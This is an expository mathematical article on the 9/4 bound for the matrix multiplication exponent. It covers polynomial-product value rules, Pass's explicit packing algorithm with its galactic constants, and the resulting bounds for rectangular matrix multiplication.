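Filmus's proof, which keeps the older definition of value, cancels auxiliary tensors in the limit instead. Li explains why this works. If C ⊗ T converts to C ⊗ S, then one can convert N factors of T one at a time, reusing the same C. Supplying C takes a fixed number of multiplications, whose effect on the N-th root vanishes as N grows. Li also defines a "catalytic value", which allows one auxiliary matrix product and requires a single matrix product as output. The yield is then the ratio of the two volumes, and the parameter τ is no longer needed.

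### Four rules for polynomial products

From here on, τ = ω/3. Define

F(a,b) = V_τ(P_{a,b})^(1/τ).

For a matrix product, V_τ^(1/τ) is the volume, so F(a,b) is the volume of a matrix product that would be worth as much as P_{a,b}. Doğan and colleagues derive the bound from four rules:

| Rule | Source |
|---|---|
| F(1,b) = b | P_{1,b} is the matrix product ⟨1,1,b⟩ |
| F(a,b) = F(b,a) | exchanging the two polynomials only permutes legs |
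| 2F(a,b) ≥ F(a,b−1) + F(a,b+1) for b ≥ 2 | concavity degeneration |
| F(a,4a−1) ≥ 3F(a,a) | tripling degeneration |

The last two rules use superadditivity, meaning that the volumes of products that share an input add up. The left side of the concavity rule has two copies of P_{a,b} with a common first polynomial, which together form P_{a,b} ⊗ ⟨1,1,2⟩. This has value 2^τ·V_τ(P_{a,b}), and taking the power 1/τ gives 2F(a,b). One of the three short products in the tripling rule has its second and third legs exchanged, but it still contributes F(a,a) like the other two because symmetrisation makes the value the same for all orders of the legs.

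Evaluation gives an upper limit on F. Since P_{a,a} has asymptotic rank 2a − 1,

F(a,a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω).

There is also a matching lower bound. Amanov and colleagues scale the terms fᵢgⱼ of P_{a,a} by ε^((i−j)²), so that only the products fᵢgᵢ remain as ε → 0. No two of these products share an input or an output coefficient, so P_{a,a} degenerates to a independent scalar multiplications. The value of P_{a,a} is therefore at least a, and F(a,a) is at least a^(3/ω).

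Together, these limits imply that F(a,a) grows like a^(3/ω), so a smaller ω means faster growth. To prove ω ≤ 9/4, it is enough to show that the four rules imply that F(a,a) grows at least as fast as a^(4/3).

### Where 4/3 comes from

A rough calculation already gives the right exponent. Suppose that for long polynomials F behaves like a smooth function of degree s, meaning that multiplying both lengths by λ multiplies F by λ^s. Only the proportions of the lengths then matter. Write f(1,b) for this limiting function when the lengths are in the ratio 1 to b. The −1 in 4a − 1 becomes negligible, and the tripling rule reads

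f(1,4) ≥ 3f(1,1).

Increasing both lengths by one per cent increases f by about s per cent. At equal lengths, symmetry gives each length half of this effect, so the slope of f in b at the point (1,1) is (s/2)·f(1,1). A concave function lies on or below its tangent, and going from b = 1 to b = 4 is a distance of 3. So

3f(1,1) ≤ f(1,4) ≤ f(1,1) + 3·(s/2)·f(1,1).

Dividing by f(1,1) gives 3 ≤ 1 + 3s/2, or s ≥ 4/3. Since s = 3/ω, this means ω ≤ 9/4.

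Without the exchanged product, a polynomial of length about 3a yields two products of length a, separated by a gap. The tangent then gives 2 ≤ 1 + 2·(s/2), so s ≥ 1 and ω ≤ 3, which is no better than the textbook method. Filling the gap with the exchanged product is enough to lower the bound to 9/4, although the polynomial must then have length 4a instead of 3a. Longer patterns do not improve the bound further. Five alternating products need a length of about 7a, and 5 ≤ 1 + 6·(s/2) gives s ≥ 4/3 again.

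The tangent also gives the best bound at equal lengths. When the second polynomial is twice as long as the first, tripling and concavity show that a 1 per cent increase in the longer length raises f by at least 0.8 per cent, and the same increase in the shorter length raises it by at least 0.5 per cent. These add up to s ≥ 1.3, which gives only ω ≤ 2.308. At equal lengths the two lower bounds are 2/3 each, so s ≥ 4/3 and ω ≤ 9/4.

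### The induction

The exact proof moves along the diagonal from F(a,a) to F(a+1,a+1), lengthening one polynomial at a time. It uses concavity over a longer distance:

(p + 1)·F(a,b) ≥ p·F(a,b−1) + F(a,b+p).

The inequality means that F(a,b) lies on or above the straight line between its values at b − 1 and b + p. Doğan and colleagues derive it directly from their version of the concavity degeneration that starts from p + 1 copies.

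First lengthen the second polynomial from a to a + 1. Taking b = a + 1 and p = 3a − 2 makes the far end of the line 4a − 1, where the tripling rule applies:

```
(3a − 1)·F(a,a+1)  ≥  (3a − 2)·F(a,a) + F(a,4a−1)
                   ≥  (3a − 2)·F(a,a) + 3·F(a,a)
                   =  (3a + 1)·F(a,a)
```

By symmetry, F(a,a+1) = F(a+1,a). Now keep the polynomial of length a + 1 fixed and lengthen the other one. With b = a + 1 and p = 3a + 2, the far end is 4a + 3, which is 4(a+1) − 1, so tripling applies again:

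```
(3a + 3)·F(a+1,a+1)  ≥  (3a + 2)·F(a+1,a) + F(a+1,4a+3)
                     ≥  (3a + 2)·F(a+1,a) + 3·F(a+1,a+1)
```

The unknown F(a+1,a+1) appears on both sides, so we subtract three copies of it from each side to get 3a·F(a+1,a+1) ≥ (3a + 2)·F(a+1,a). In terms of products, each round uses 3a + 3 copies of P_{a+1,a+1} and returns three that the next round can reuse, like the leftover P_{2,2} in the chain described earlier.

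Together, the two steps give

F(a+1,a+1) ≥ F(a,a) · (3a + 1)(3a + 2) / (3a(3a − 1)).

For a = 1, the fraction is 20/6, so F(2,2) ≥ 10/3. The chain on copies of P_{2,2} also gave 10/3, a total volume of 10 for every three copies.

Starting from F(1,1) = 1 and multiplying these fractions gives a closed formula. The factors (3i + 2)/(3i − 1) cancel one another except at the ends, where they leave (3a − 1)/2. Therefore

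F(a,a) ≥ (3a − 1)/2 · (1 + 1/3)(1 + 1/6)(1 + 1/9) ⋯ (1 + 1/(3(a−1))).

The first factor grows like a. The logarithm of the remaining product is close to a third of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like the logarithm of a, so the product itself grows like a^(1/3). Together they grow like a^(4/3). To get an inequality that holds for every a, Doğan and colleagues check that each fraction in the induction is at least ((a + 1)/a)^(4/3). Multiplying these gives F(a,a) ≥ a^(4/3).

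Combined with the upper limit from evaluation,

a^(4/3) ≤ F(a,a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω) for every a.

If ω were larger than 9/4, the exponent 3/ω on the right would be smaller than 4/3, and the left side would exceed the right for large a. So ω ≤ 9/4.

### The same argument with spectral points

A spectral point φ can take different values on ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩, which makes the original argument slightly longer. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the base-2 logarithms of these values, in that order. Their sum is log₂ φ(⟨2,2,2⟩), so the aim is to show that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4 for every φ.

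The exchanged product can now have a different value from the other two. Amanov and colleagues therefore follow two functions of b for each fixed a. When p₁ is positive, let g(b) be φ(P_{a,b})^(1/p₁), and let h(b) be the same quantity for P_{a,b} with its second and third legs exchanged. Both functions are concave, and tripling gives

2g(b) + h(b) ≤ g(3b + a − 1) and 2h(b) + g(b) ≤ h(3b + a − 1).

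By concavity, the next step from b to b + 1 increases each function by at least its average increase between b and 3b + a − 1. That average is at least (g(b) + h(b))/(2b + a − 1) for both. If g is larger than h, this is a smaller relative increase for g than for h, but the product gh still grows at least as fast as it would if the two were equal:

g(b+1)·h(b+1) ≥ (1 + 2/(2b + a − 1))²·g(b)·h(b).

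This step uses only the inequality (g + h)² ≥ 4gh. When p₁ = 0, the corresponding growth bound holds because φ(P_{a,b}) never decreases as b grows.

P_{n,n} has six versions, one for each order of its legs. Multiplying the values of φ on all six treats the three exponents alike and gives a product of at least n^(8(p₁+p₂+p₃)/3). Each value is at most 2n − 1 by evaluation, so the product is at most (2n − 1)^6. Comparing the two bounds as n grows gives 8(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 ≤ 6, or p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4.

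The two proofs symmetrise at different points. Doğan and colleagues build symmetrisation into the definition of value, so a single function F is enough. The proof using spectral points symmetrises at the end, after estimating each leg separately.

### How slowly the bound approaches 9/4

Each fixed length a already gives a bound on ω, namely

ω ≤ 3·log(2a − 1) / log F(a,a),

where one can replace F(a,a) by the lower bound from the induction. Amanov and colleagues reach the same formula through spectral points. It gives the following values:

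| a | Multiplications for P_{a,a} | Lower bound on F(a,a) | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.7375 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.22 | 2.6411 |
| 10 | 19 | 34.6 | 2.4927 |
| 100 | 199 | 776 | 2.3864 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 16,790 | 2.3437 |
| 10,000 | 19,999 | 361,900 | 2.3213 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 | 168 million | 2.2982 |

The lengths can also be unequal in the smallest cases. The single tripling step on P_{2,4} gave ω ≤ 3·log 5/log 6, just below 2.695, which is better than the bound from P_{2,2}. P_{3,3} also takes five multiplications but has a value of at least 6.22, compared with 6 for P_{2,4}, so it gives an even better bound. Reaching 6.22 requires ever longer chains that reuse their leftovers.

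The bound first drops below the August 2026 record of 2.371177 at about a = 190. Matching the bound of 2.3211 from Strassen's tensor requires polynomials with more than 10,000 coefficients.

The slow convergence comes from a constant factor. For large a, the induction shows that F(a,a) is at least about 1.68·a^(4/3). If ω were exactly 9/4, evaluation would limit F(a,a) to (2a − 1)^(4/3), or about 2.52·a^(4/3). The two estimates have the same exponent, but the second is 1.5 times the first however long the polynomials are. This factor affects the bound on ω only through its logarithm, divided by the logarithm of F(a,a), so the excess over 9/4 is about

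0.68 / (ln a + 0.39).

Halving the excess therefore requires roughly squaring a. This formula gives a bound below 2.26 only when the polynomials have more than 10^29 coefficients. Each bound in the table is also a limit, because the separation step reaches it only as the power of the tensor tends to infinity.

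## An explicit recursive algorithm

OpenAI's bound implies that for every exponent τ above 9/4, there is some size v and an identity for multiplying two v-by-v matrices with fewer than v^τ products. The proof gives no way to find such an identity except by trying all possible ones.

Two authors supplied such identities at the end of October. On 27 October, Shpilka (2026) explained the original proof and gave his own algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Rafael Pass followed on 30 October with *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Doğan and colleagues credit both with explicit algorithms whose exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4.

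Pass defines a packing as a way to compute many polynomial products from fewer ones, using only linear operations to encode the inputs and decode the outputs. His algorithm starts from a product of two large matrices of numbers. Each round replaces it with products of smaller matrices whose entries are longer polynomials. After enough rounds, the matrices are small, and the algorithm multiplies the polynomials efficiently by evaluating them. The exponent depends on how fast the matrices shrink compared with how fast the polynomials grow.

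Amanov and colleagues sketch a similar reduction by hand. They start with n copies of P_{a,a} that share an input, and suppose that concavity and tripling turn these into s + t matrix products of volume a. One product of matrices of side (a(s+t))² then reduces, asymptotically, to (2a − 1)^6 products of matrices of side n². The sketch does not determine how large s + t can be, so they use duality to settle this. Pass avoids the question by using a single packing in every round.

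### Getting c + 2 products from c

All the products in the basic packing have the same left factor f, with a coefficients. The aim is to compute f·g₁, …, f·g_{c+1}, where each g has b coefficients, from only c products. Encode neighbouring polynomials together:

eⱼ = gⱼ − x·gⱼ₊₁, for j from 1 to c.

Each eⱼ has b + 1 coefficients. Multiply each of them by f, shift the results and add them up:

f·e₁ + x·f·e₂ + … + x^(c−1)·f·e_c = f·g₁ − x^c·f·g_{c+1}.

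The intermediate terms cancel. The first product on the right ends at position a + b − 2 and the second starts at position c, so if c ≥ a + b − 1, they don't overlap and we can read off f·g₁. Subtracting f·e₁ from f·g₁ leaves x·f·g₂, which gives f·g₂. Repeating this step gives the remaining products.

This saves one product but makes the remaining ones longer, so there is no net gain yet. The encoded polynomials have c(b + 1) coefficients in total, at least as many as the (c + 1)b coefficients of the originals.

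The sum has an empty stretch between its two ends, however, and for c ≥ a + 2b − 1 this gap is at least b positions wide. Pass uses it to carry one more product. Take another polynomial q = q₀ + q₁x + … with a + b − 1 coefficients, and give one coefficient to each eⱼ:

eⱼ = gⱼ − x·gⱼ₊₁ + ε·qⱼ₋₁·x^b.

Once the coefficients of q run out, the remaining eⱼ get zeros. The new term sits at position b, which x·gⱼ₊₁ already occupies, so the encoded polynomials are no longer than before. The sum becomes

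f·g₁ + ε·x^b·f·q − x^c·f·g_{c+1}.

The product f·q is usually too long for the gap and overlaps both neighbours. Its middle b coefficients, at positions a − 1 to a + b − 2, lie inside the gap, and dividing them by ε gives their exact values. Everywhere else, q contributes only terms with a factor ε, which vanish in the limit.

The smallest case has a = b = 1 and c = 2, so f, g₁, g₂, g₃ and q are all single numbers:

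```
e₁ = g₁ + (εq − g₂)x
e₂ = g₂ − g₃x

f·e₁ + x·f·e₂  =  f·g₁ + ε f·q x − f·g₃ x²
```

The three coefficients give f·g₁, f·q and f·g₃. Subtracting f·e₁ from f·g₁ leaves (f·g₂ − ε f·q)x, which gives the fourth product, f·g₂, in the limit. Two products therefore yield four, but each of the two multiplies f by a polynomial with two coefficients, so the packing still uses four multiplications of numbers, as many as the direct method.

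With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, three copies of P_{2,2} become four copies of P_{2,1} and one inner product, ⟨1,2,1⟩. These five outputs contain ten products of numbers, but evaluation computes the three copies of P_{2,2} with nine multiplications, a saving of one. One round of the chain on P_{2,2} described earlier gave the same five outputs.

The agreement is no accident. In the notation for tensors, the packing is

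P_{a,b+1} ⊗ ⟨1,1,c⟩ ⊵ (P_{a,b} ⊗ ⟨1,1,c+1⟩) ⊕₁ (23)·P_{a,b}, for c ≥ a + 2b − 1.

Concavity turns c copies of P_{a,b+1} into c − 1 copies of P_{a,b} and one P_{a,b+c}. When c = a + 2b − 1, P_{a,b+c} is exactly long enough for tripling to produce three more products of length b. The packing combines the concavity and tripling steps. It also leaves no position unused at this value of c, because the two sides have the same number of right-hand coefficients, c(b + 1), and the same number of outputs, c(a + b).

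A more flexible version shifts by t places instead of one. Each source polynomial then has b + t coefficients and carries a block of t coefficients of q, and the condition becomes ct ≥ a + 2b − 1. For c = 1 this is OpenAI's three-for-one step.

When both polynomials have length L and c is about 3L, one application multiplies the number of products by 1 + 2/c and shortens the polynomials by a factor of 1 + 3/c. The rest of the construction repeats this step until it yields a matrix multiplication algorithm.

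### Full products, middle products and the dual packing

The extra output is the exchanged product (23)·P_{a,b}, which Pass calls a middle product. An ordinary P_{a,b} is a full product.

The packing uses only full products but returns one middle product among its outputs. To repeat it, one also needs a packing that uses middle products, and transposition provides this without a new construction. For a fixed f, every product is a linear map of the right-hand input, so the packing is an identity between matrices,

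T = D·S·E,

where E encodes, S carries out the c multiplications by f, and D decodes. Transposing both sides gives

Tᵀ = Eᵀ·Sᵀ·Dᵀ.

The transposed algorithm encodes with Dᵀ and decodes with Eᵀ. As in the tripling degeneration, transposing turns full products with f into middle products with f, and vice versa, up to the order of the coefficients. So c middle products of length b + 1 yield c + 1 middle products and one full product of length b. f still enters every product unchanged.

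### More variables for a larger gain

Running the packing and its dual side by side turns c products of each kind into c + 2 of each kind, so the ratio stays at (c + 2)/c. Using them in different variables instead multiplies the gains.

To multiply (c + 2)² right-hand polynomials in x and y by the same polynomial f(x, y), the algorithm arranges them in a square table. The first c + 1 rows require the full product in x, and the last row requires the middle product in x. The first c + 1 columns require the middle product in y, and the last column requires the full product in y. Each column therefore has the combination of products that the packing in x computes, and each row has the combination that the dual packing in y computes. Encoding first down the columns and then along the rows reduces the table to c by c. For c = 4, the algorithm computes 16 products and decodes 36 from them.

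The method uses 2d variables, with the packing in the first d and the dual in the last d, and computes (c + 2)^(2d) outputs from c^(2d) products.

The next round needs outputs of the same kind as its sources. Every source is full in the first d variables and middle in the last d, but an output can be full or middle in any variable. Pass keeps only the balanced outputs, which are full in exactly d variables and middle in the other d. The full variables need not be the first d. For c = 4 and two variables, 26 of the 36 outputs are balanced. Of these, 25 are full in x and middle in y, and one is full in y and middle in x.

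A short count shows that enough outputs are balanced in general. If an output is middle in h of the first d variables, it has to be full in h of the last d. The first half allows

N_h = C(d,h)·(c + 1)^(d−h)

possibilities, where C(d,h) is the number of ways to choose the h variables. Because the second half uses the dual packing, it allows equally many. The number of balanced outputs is therefore N₀² + N₁² + … + N_d², whereas the number of all outputs is (N₀ + N₁ + … + N_d)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of d + 1 squares is at least 1/(d + 1) of the square of the sum. So at least (c + 2)^(2d)/(d + 1) outputs are balanced. The factor d + 1 is harmless because the gain, ((c + 2)/c)^(2d), grows exponentially in d.

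This is also why half of the variables use the dual packing. If they all used the original packing, every source would be full in every variable. Only (c + 1)^(2d) outputs would match, and the algorithm would use none of the middle products, which make the packing worthwhile.

Keeping only balanced outputs resembles the step in the proof of the entropy inequality where we kept only words with given numbers of each letter. The next step also has a counterpart in that proof.

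### Making the left inputs independent

The balanced outputs still share f, and they differ in which variables are full and which are middle. Renaming the variables would make the outputs alike, but each output needs a different renaming, and each renaming also changes f. The left inputs must therefore become independent before the renaming.

Write w for the number of balanced outputs kept and u = c^(2d) for the number of sources. The goal is to multiply w unrelated left inputs f₁, …, f_w, each by its own row of w right-hand inputs gᵢ₀, gᵢ₁, …, gᵢ,w₋₁. Pass combines them with the help of a new variable ξ:

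- F(ξ) is the polynomial of degree at most w − 1 with F(i) = fᵢ for i from 1 to w.
- Gᵢ(ξ) is the polynomial of degree at most w − 1 with Gᵢ(i + εj) = gᵢⱼ for j from 0 to w − 1.

Each product F·Gᵢ has degree at most 2w − 2 in ξ, so its values at 2w − 1 points determine it. At each of these points, the w products F(ξ)·Gᵢ(ξ) have the same left factor, and a single run of the packing computes them all. Interpolation then recovers F·Gᵢ. Its value at ξ = i + εj is F(i + εj)·gᵢⱼ, which tends to fᵢ·gᵢⱼ as ε goes to 0.

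For w = 2 the polynomials are

```
F(ξ)  = f₁  + (ξ − 1)(f₂ − f₁)
G₁(ξ) = g₁₀ + (ξ − 1)(g₁₁ − g₁₀)/ε
G₂(ξ) = g₂₀ + (ξ − 2)(g₂₁ − g₂₀)/ε
```

and three runs, at ξ = 0, 1 and 2, determine both F·G₁ and F·G₂. The value of F·G₁ at ξ = 1 is f₁g₁₀. At ξ = 1 + ε it is (f₁ + ε(f₂ − f₁))·g₁₁, which tends to f₁g₁₁.

The points i + εj are far enough apart to give the right-hand inputs w independent values, but as ε → 0 the left input's value at each of them approaches its value at i. Dividing by powers of ε, up to ε^(w−1), would magnify the packing's errors. Pass therefore runs the packing with ε^w in place of ε, so that the errors stay small after the division.

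The number of runs, 2w − 1, is the number of copies the separation lemma needs for w blocks and r = w. Lü's version of that step also evaluates the shared input close to fixed points. Pass says the choice of i + εj came from OpenAI's Codex, which he had asked for a proof based on Reed–Muller decoding, a technique from the theory of error-correcting codes.

Within one run, the u source products have the same left factor, so they form a single product of one polynomial and a row of u polynomials. In total, w products with rows of length w have become 2w − 1 products with rows of length u. The rows shrink by a factor of w/u, roughly ((c + 2)/c)^(2d)/(d + 1), while the number of products less than doubles. Because the left inputs are independent, the variables in each output can be renamed separately, and all the outputs then take the same form as the sources.

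### Shrinking all three matrix dimensions

So far the reduction has decreased only the row length, which is the number of columns of the right-hand matrix. Exchanging the two inputs gives a reduction for the number of rows of the left-hand matrix, and exchanging the left input with the output gives one for the inner dimension, over which products of entries are summed.

Nesting the three versions reduces w³ products of w-by-w matrices to fewer than 8w³ products of smaller, u-by-u matrices, whose entries are longer polynomials.

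The entries now combine full and middle products in three different role assignments. This covers all six ways to permute the legs of P_{a,b}, each d times, so the polynomial part is the d-th power of the symmetrisation Q_{a,b} of P_{a,b}, the product of six versions used in the theoretical proofs. Since exchanging the inputs turns P_{a,b} into P_{b,a}, Q_{a,b} and Q_{b,a} differ only in the order of their factors.

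Pass needs this symmetry because the packing lengthens only the second polynomial. If a stayed fixed while b grew, the saving would eventually disappear. So after each application he swaps the two lengths and applies the reduction again:

Q_{L,L} → Q_{L,L′} = Q_{L′,L} → Q_{L′,L′}.

The two arrows are reductions, and the step between them only renames variables. Together they form a round.

### From rounds to an exponent

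For a fixed c, the shift t has to be large enough for both halves of the round. In the second half, the first polynomial already has length L + t, so the condition is ct ≥ 3L + t − 1. The smallest suitable t is about 3L/(c − 1), and each round lengthens the polynomials by a factor of about

ρ = 1 + 3/(c − 1).

A round shrinks the side of the matrices by a factor of Λ, the square of w/u rounded down, because it applies the reduction twice. Each application multiplies the number of products by at most 8, which makes 64 per round. Starting from matrices of numbers, which are matrices of polynomials of length 1, k rounds have the following effect:

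| | At the start | After k rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the matrices | w²·Λ^k | w² |
| Length L of the polynomials | 1 | at most a constant times ρ^k |
| Number of products | w³ | 64^k·w³ |

Pass multiplies each remaining pair of small matrices by the textbook method, which takes w⁶ products of entries. Computing one product of entries by evaluation takes (2L − 1)^(6d) multiplications, since Q_{L,L} contains 6d polynomial products. The total number of multiplications is at most a constant times (64·ρ^(6d))^k. This total covers w³ matrix products, of which the algorithm needs only one, but the extra products do not affect the exponent because w does not depend on k.

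As k grows, the exponent approaches

log(64·ρ^(6d)) / log Λ.

For large d the constant 64 no longer matters, and neither does the factor d + 1 lost to unbalanced outputs. The numerator is then close to 6d·log ρ and the denominator to 4d·log(1 + 2/c). So for each c, the method achieves every exponent above

(3/2)·log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Threshold for the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
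| 3 | 2.691 |
| 4 | 2.564 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 20 | 2.307 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

With c = 2, each round makes the polynomials four times as long, and the result is no better than the textbook method. With c = 3, the threshold is below Strassen's 2.807, and c = 10 is the smallest value that beats the August 2026 record of 2.371177.

For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the threshold tends to 9/4. The threshold exceeds 9/4 by about 9/(8c).

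As in the theoretical proof, the bound depends on the product in the gap. Without it, the ratio would be 2 instead of 3/2, and the exponent would be 3.

Pass notes that the later steps work not just for polynomials but for any family of products that has the same symmetry in its two lengths and reduces to matrix multiplication when both lengths are 1. If the work needed to compute a product grows like L^κ, the bound on ω depends on the ratio of κ·log ρ to the logarithm of the gain in the number of products. Polynomial packings bring this ratio down to 3/2, and a ratio of 4/3 would have given ω = 2. The November lower bound rules out any such family with a ratio below 3/2.

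### A fixed identity in integer arithmetic

The construction still contains ε. Pass removes it with an interpolation argument that Dario Bini published in 1980. The algorithm nests the identity h times, runs the result for enough different rational values of ε, and interpolates to find the constant terms of the outputs. The number of runs grows only in proportion to h, so the exponential gain from nesting outweighs the extra runs for some finite h.

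For every τ above 9/4, one can compute whole numbers v and r, with r < v^τ, and an exact identity with rational coefficients that multiplies any two v-by-v matrices using r products of linear combinations of their entries. Strassen's identity has the same form, with v = 2 and r = 7, and the same block recursion turns Pass's identity into an algorithm that uses O(n^τ) operations.

Because the coefficients are rational, the algorithm can work entirely with integers. Clearing denominators gives an identity that computes Δ·AB for some fixed integer Δ, and the algorithm divides the results by Δ at each level of the recursion. These divisions are always exact, so there are no rounding errors, even though the construction started from a limit in which ε tends to 0. If the input entries have b bits, all intermediate numbers have O(b + log n) bits.

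The final theorem is that, for every γ > 0, an explicit algorithm multiplies two n-by-n integer matrices in O(n^(9/4+γ)) integer operations. Each γ has its own identity, and the identities grow without limit as γ approaches 0. The theorem does not give a single algorithm that runs in O(n^(9/4)) operations.

An explicit construction is also easier to formalise. The AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Pass's theorem in a single run. The proof has about 3,600 lines. OpenAI's Lean development of the 9/4 bound has about 20,700, though it also includes much general-purpose material. Pass's version proves the bound for rational matrices with rational constants, whereas OpenAI's works over the complex numbers, where an implementation might have to approximate the constants.

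### Enormous constants

None of this speeds up multiplication for matrices of any practical size. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the usual term for methods that are useful only on inputs far larger than any that could exist. Xie observes that OpenAI's original argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size", and Pass does not estimate one either.

His formulas do give the size of the identities. The construction works for an exponent τ only if 64·ρ^(6d) is less than Λ^τ, and the matrices in the identity have at least w² rows. Every permitted choice of c and d that gives an exponent below Strassen's from 1969 makes w larger than 10^100, so the matrices have more than 10^200 rows, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An exponent below the record of August 2026 requires more than 10^8,000 rows.

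The proof behind these figures uses loose estimates, such as the factors 64 and d + 1, and tighter estimates would reduce the figures. The real matrices would be larger than these figures, because the number of rounds k and the nesting that removes ε both increase the size.

Additions further slow the algorithm, because each of the r products can involve all v² blocks of both matrices. Forming these combinations directly makes the constant in front of n^τ of order v². *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) gives a general technique that reduces this constant to v^(o(1)), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of v. That would speed up the algorithm on gigantic matrices, but the identity would still not help with matrices that have fewer than v rows.

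The 9/4 algorithm is not unusual in this respect. Schwartz and Zwecher (2025), in *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication by Trilinear Aggregation*, point out that many fast algorithms apply only to matrices with more than 10^100 rows. Before their work, the best exponent for feasible sizes was 2.773372, which Victor Pan reached in 1982. They improved some of Pan's algorithms, and *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) describes one of the improved versions, an explicit algorithm built on an identity for 44-by-44 matrices. This algorithm uses an idea related to one that Schönhage used in 1981. After three levels of recursion in one of Pan's algorithms, eight of the remaining products form a 2-by-2 matrix product, which Strassen's identity computes with seven.

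## Rectangular matrices

Many algorithms multiply a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one, and a fast method for square matrices is not necessarily the best one for these products. For nonnegative numbers a, b and c, let ω(a,b,c) be the exponent for multiplying an n^a-by-n^b matrix by an n^b-by-n^c matrix. The square exponent ω is ω(1,1,1). Reordering a, b and c does not change the tensor rank, so we can assume a ≥ b ≥ c. The largest of the three matrices then has n^(a+b) entries, so ω(a,b,c) is at least a + b.

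The most studied shape is (1,k,1), an n-by-n^k matrix times an n^k-by-n matrix. The output has n² entries for every k, so the exponent ω(1,k,1) is at least 2. The dual exponent α is the largest k for which it equals 2. If α were 1, ω would be 2.

The 9/4 bound for square matrices gives no information about α by itself. For k up to 1, cutting the matrices into square blocks of side n^k and computing n^(2−2k) block products gives ω(1,k,1) ≤ 2 + k(ω − 2). With ω = 9/4, this bound is 2 + k/4, which exceeds 2 for every positive k.

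### The bound for every shape

The polynomial construction does better than cutting into squares. For a ≥ b ≥ c,

```
ω(a,b,c) = a + b                        if c(a + b) ≤ ab
ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)² / (4abc)     otherwise
```

For positive c, the condition in the first line is the same as 1/c ≥ 1/a + 1/b. In the second case, the bound exceeds a + b by (c(a+b) − ab)²/(4abc). This excess is zero at the threshold and grows quadratically beyond it, so the bound rises slowly at first.

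At (1,1,1) the second line gives 3²/4 = 9/4. For (1,k,1) with k ≥ 1/2 it gives

(1 + 2k)²/(4k) = 1 + k + 1/(4k).

The table compares this with cutting into squares and with the lower bound from the sizes of the matrices.

| k | Cutting into squares, ω = 9/4 | Rectangular bound | Size lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.15 | 2.0167 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.1125 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 |
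| 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.6667 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.125 | 3 |

For k = 2, the laser method's best bound was 3.250035, so even cutting into squares now does slightly better.

Uznański (2026) proved the first general bound within a day of OpenAI's release. The paper, *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, establishes the formula for all shapes over the complex numbers. The result also holds over every field of characteristic zero, because extending a field does not change asymptotic rank. Uznański obtained the note entirely through OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1, and takes no credit for it. Zhao Song's preprint *Faster asymmetric rectangular matrix multiplication* followed on 11 October and covers arbitrary fields. Doğan and colleagues describe its results as bounds for asymmetric rectangular products, with lower bounds for α and for an asymmetric version of α. On 22 October,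 Amanov and colleagues proved the whole formula over every field.

The formula is now known to be exact. Zhou credits the matching lower bound to a November 2026 manuscript by Vassilevska Williams, which uses the same geometric approach as OpenAI's lower bound for square matrices. *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor* (2026) uses the exact exponents to obtain a result that would not follow from a bound on ω alone.

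### Weighting the three legs

The proof for square matrices bounds p₁ + p₂ + p₃, the base-2 logarithms of the values of a spectral point φ at ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩. Each of the three lies between 0 and 1. For other shapes, Strassen showed that the exponent is a weighted sum, maximised over all spectral points:

ω(a,b,c) = max (a·p₂ + b·p₃ + c·p₁).

For an inner dimension of √n, this means maximising p₂ + p₃ + p₁/2. The square proof shows only that the three exponents add up to at most 9/4. This allows p₁ = 1/4 and p₂ = p₃ = 1, which would give 2.125, the same exponent as cutting the matrices into squares. Multiplying all six versions of a tensor with equal weight averages out the differences between the legs, and Uznański improves on this by tracking these differences.

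Amanov and colleagues replace the single bound on the sum by a family of quadratic constraints. For all nonnegative x₁, x₂ and x₃,

4(p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

Setting all three x's to 1 gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4 again. Other choices correspond to polynomials of unequal lengths. Here is the argument for positive integers, with S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and lower-order terms left out:

1. For each pair of legs i and j, take the polynomial product whose inputs are on these legs and have lengths n·xᵢ and n·xⱼ. Use 2xₖ copies of it, where k is the remaining leg. This makes 2S products in total.
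2. By evaluation, φ is less than nS on each product. Multiplying all 2S values gives a number G that grows at most like n^(2S).
3. For a lower bound on G, fix the input on leg i. Exchanging legs j and k turns a product with inputs on i and j into one with inputs on i and k, so tripling connects the two kinds. Let g and h be their values under φ, raised to the power 1/pᵢ. Concavity and tripling show that each extra coefficient adds at least some amount λ to both g and h, where g + h ≤ λnS.
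4. Now increase n by 1. The input on leg j gets xⱼ more coefficients, so g grows by a fraction of at least λxⱼ/g, and this happens in 2xₖ copies. Likewise, h grows by at least λxₖ/h in 2xⱼ copies. The two contributions add up to 2λxⱼxₖ(1/g + 1/h), which is at least 8xⱼxₖ/(nS), because 1/g + 1/h ≥ 4/(g + h).
5. Undoing the power 1/pᵢ multiplies this growth rate by pᵢ. Adding the rates for the three choices of i shows that G grows at least like n^(8B/S), where B = p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂.
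6. Comparing this with step 2 gives 8B/S ≤ 2S, or 4B ≤ S².

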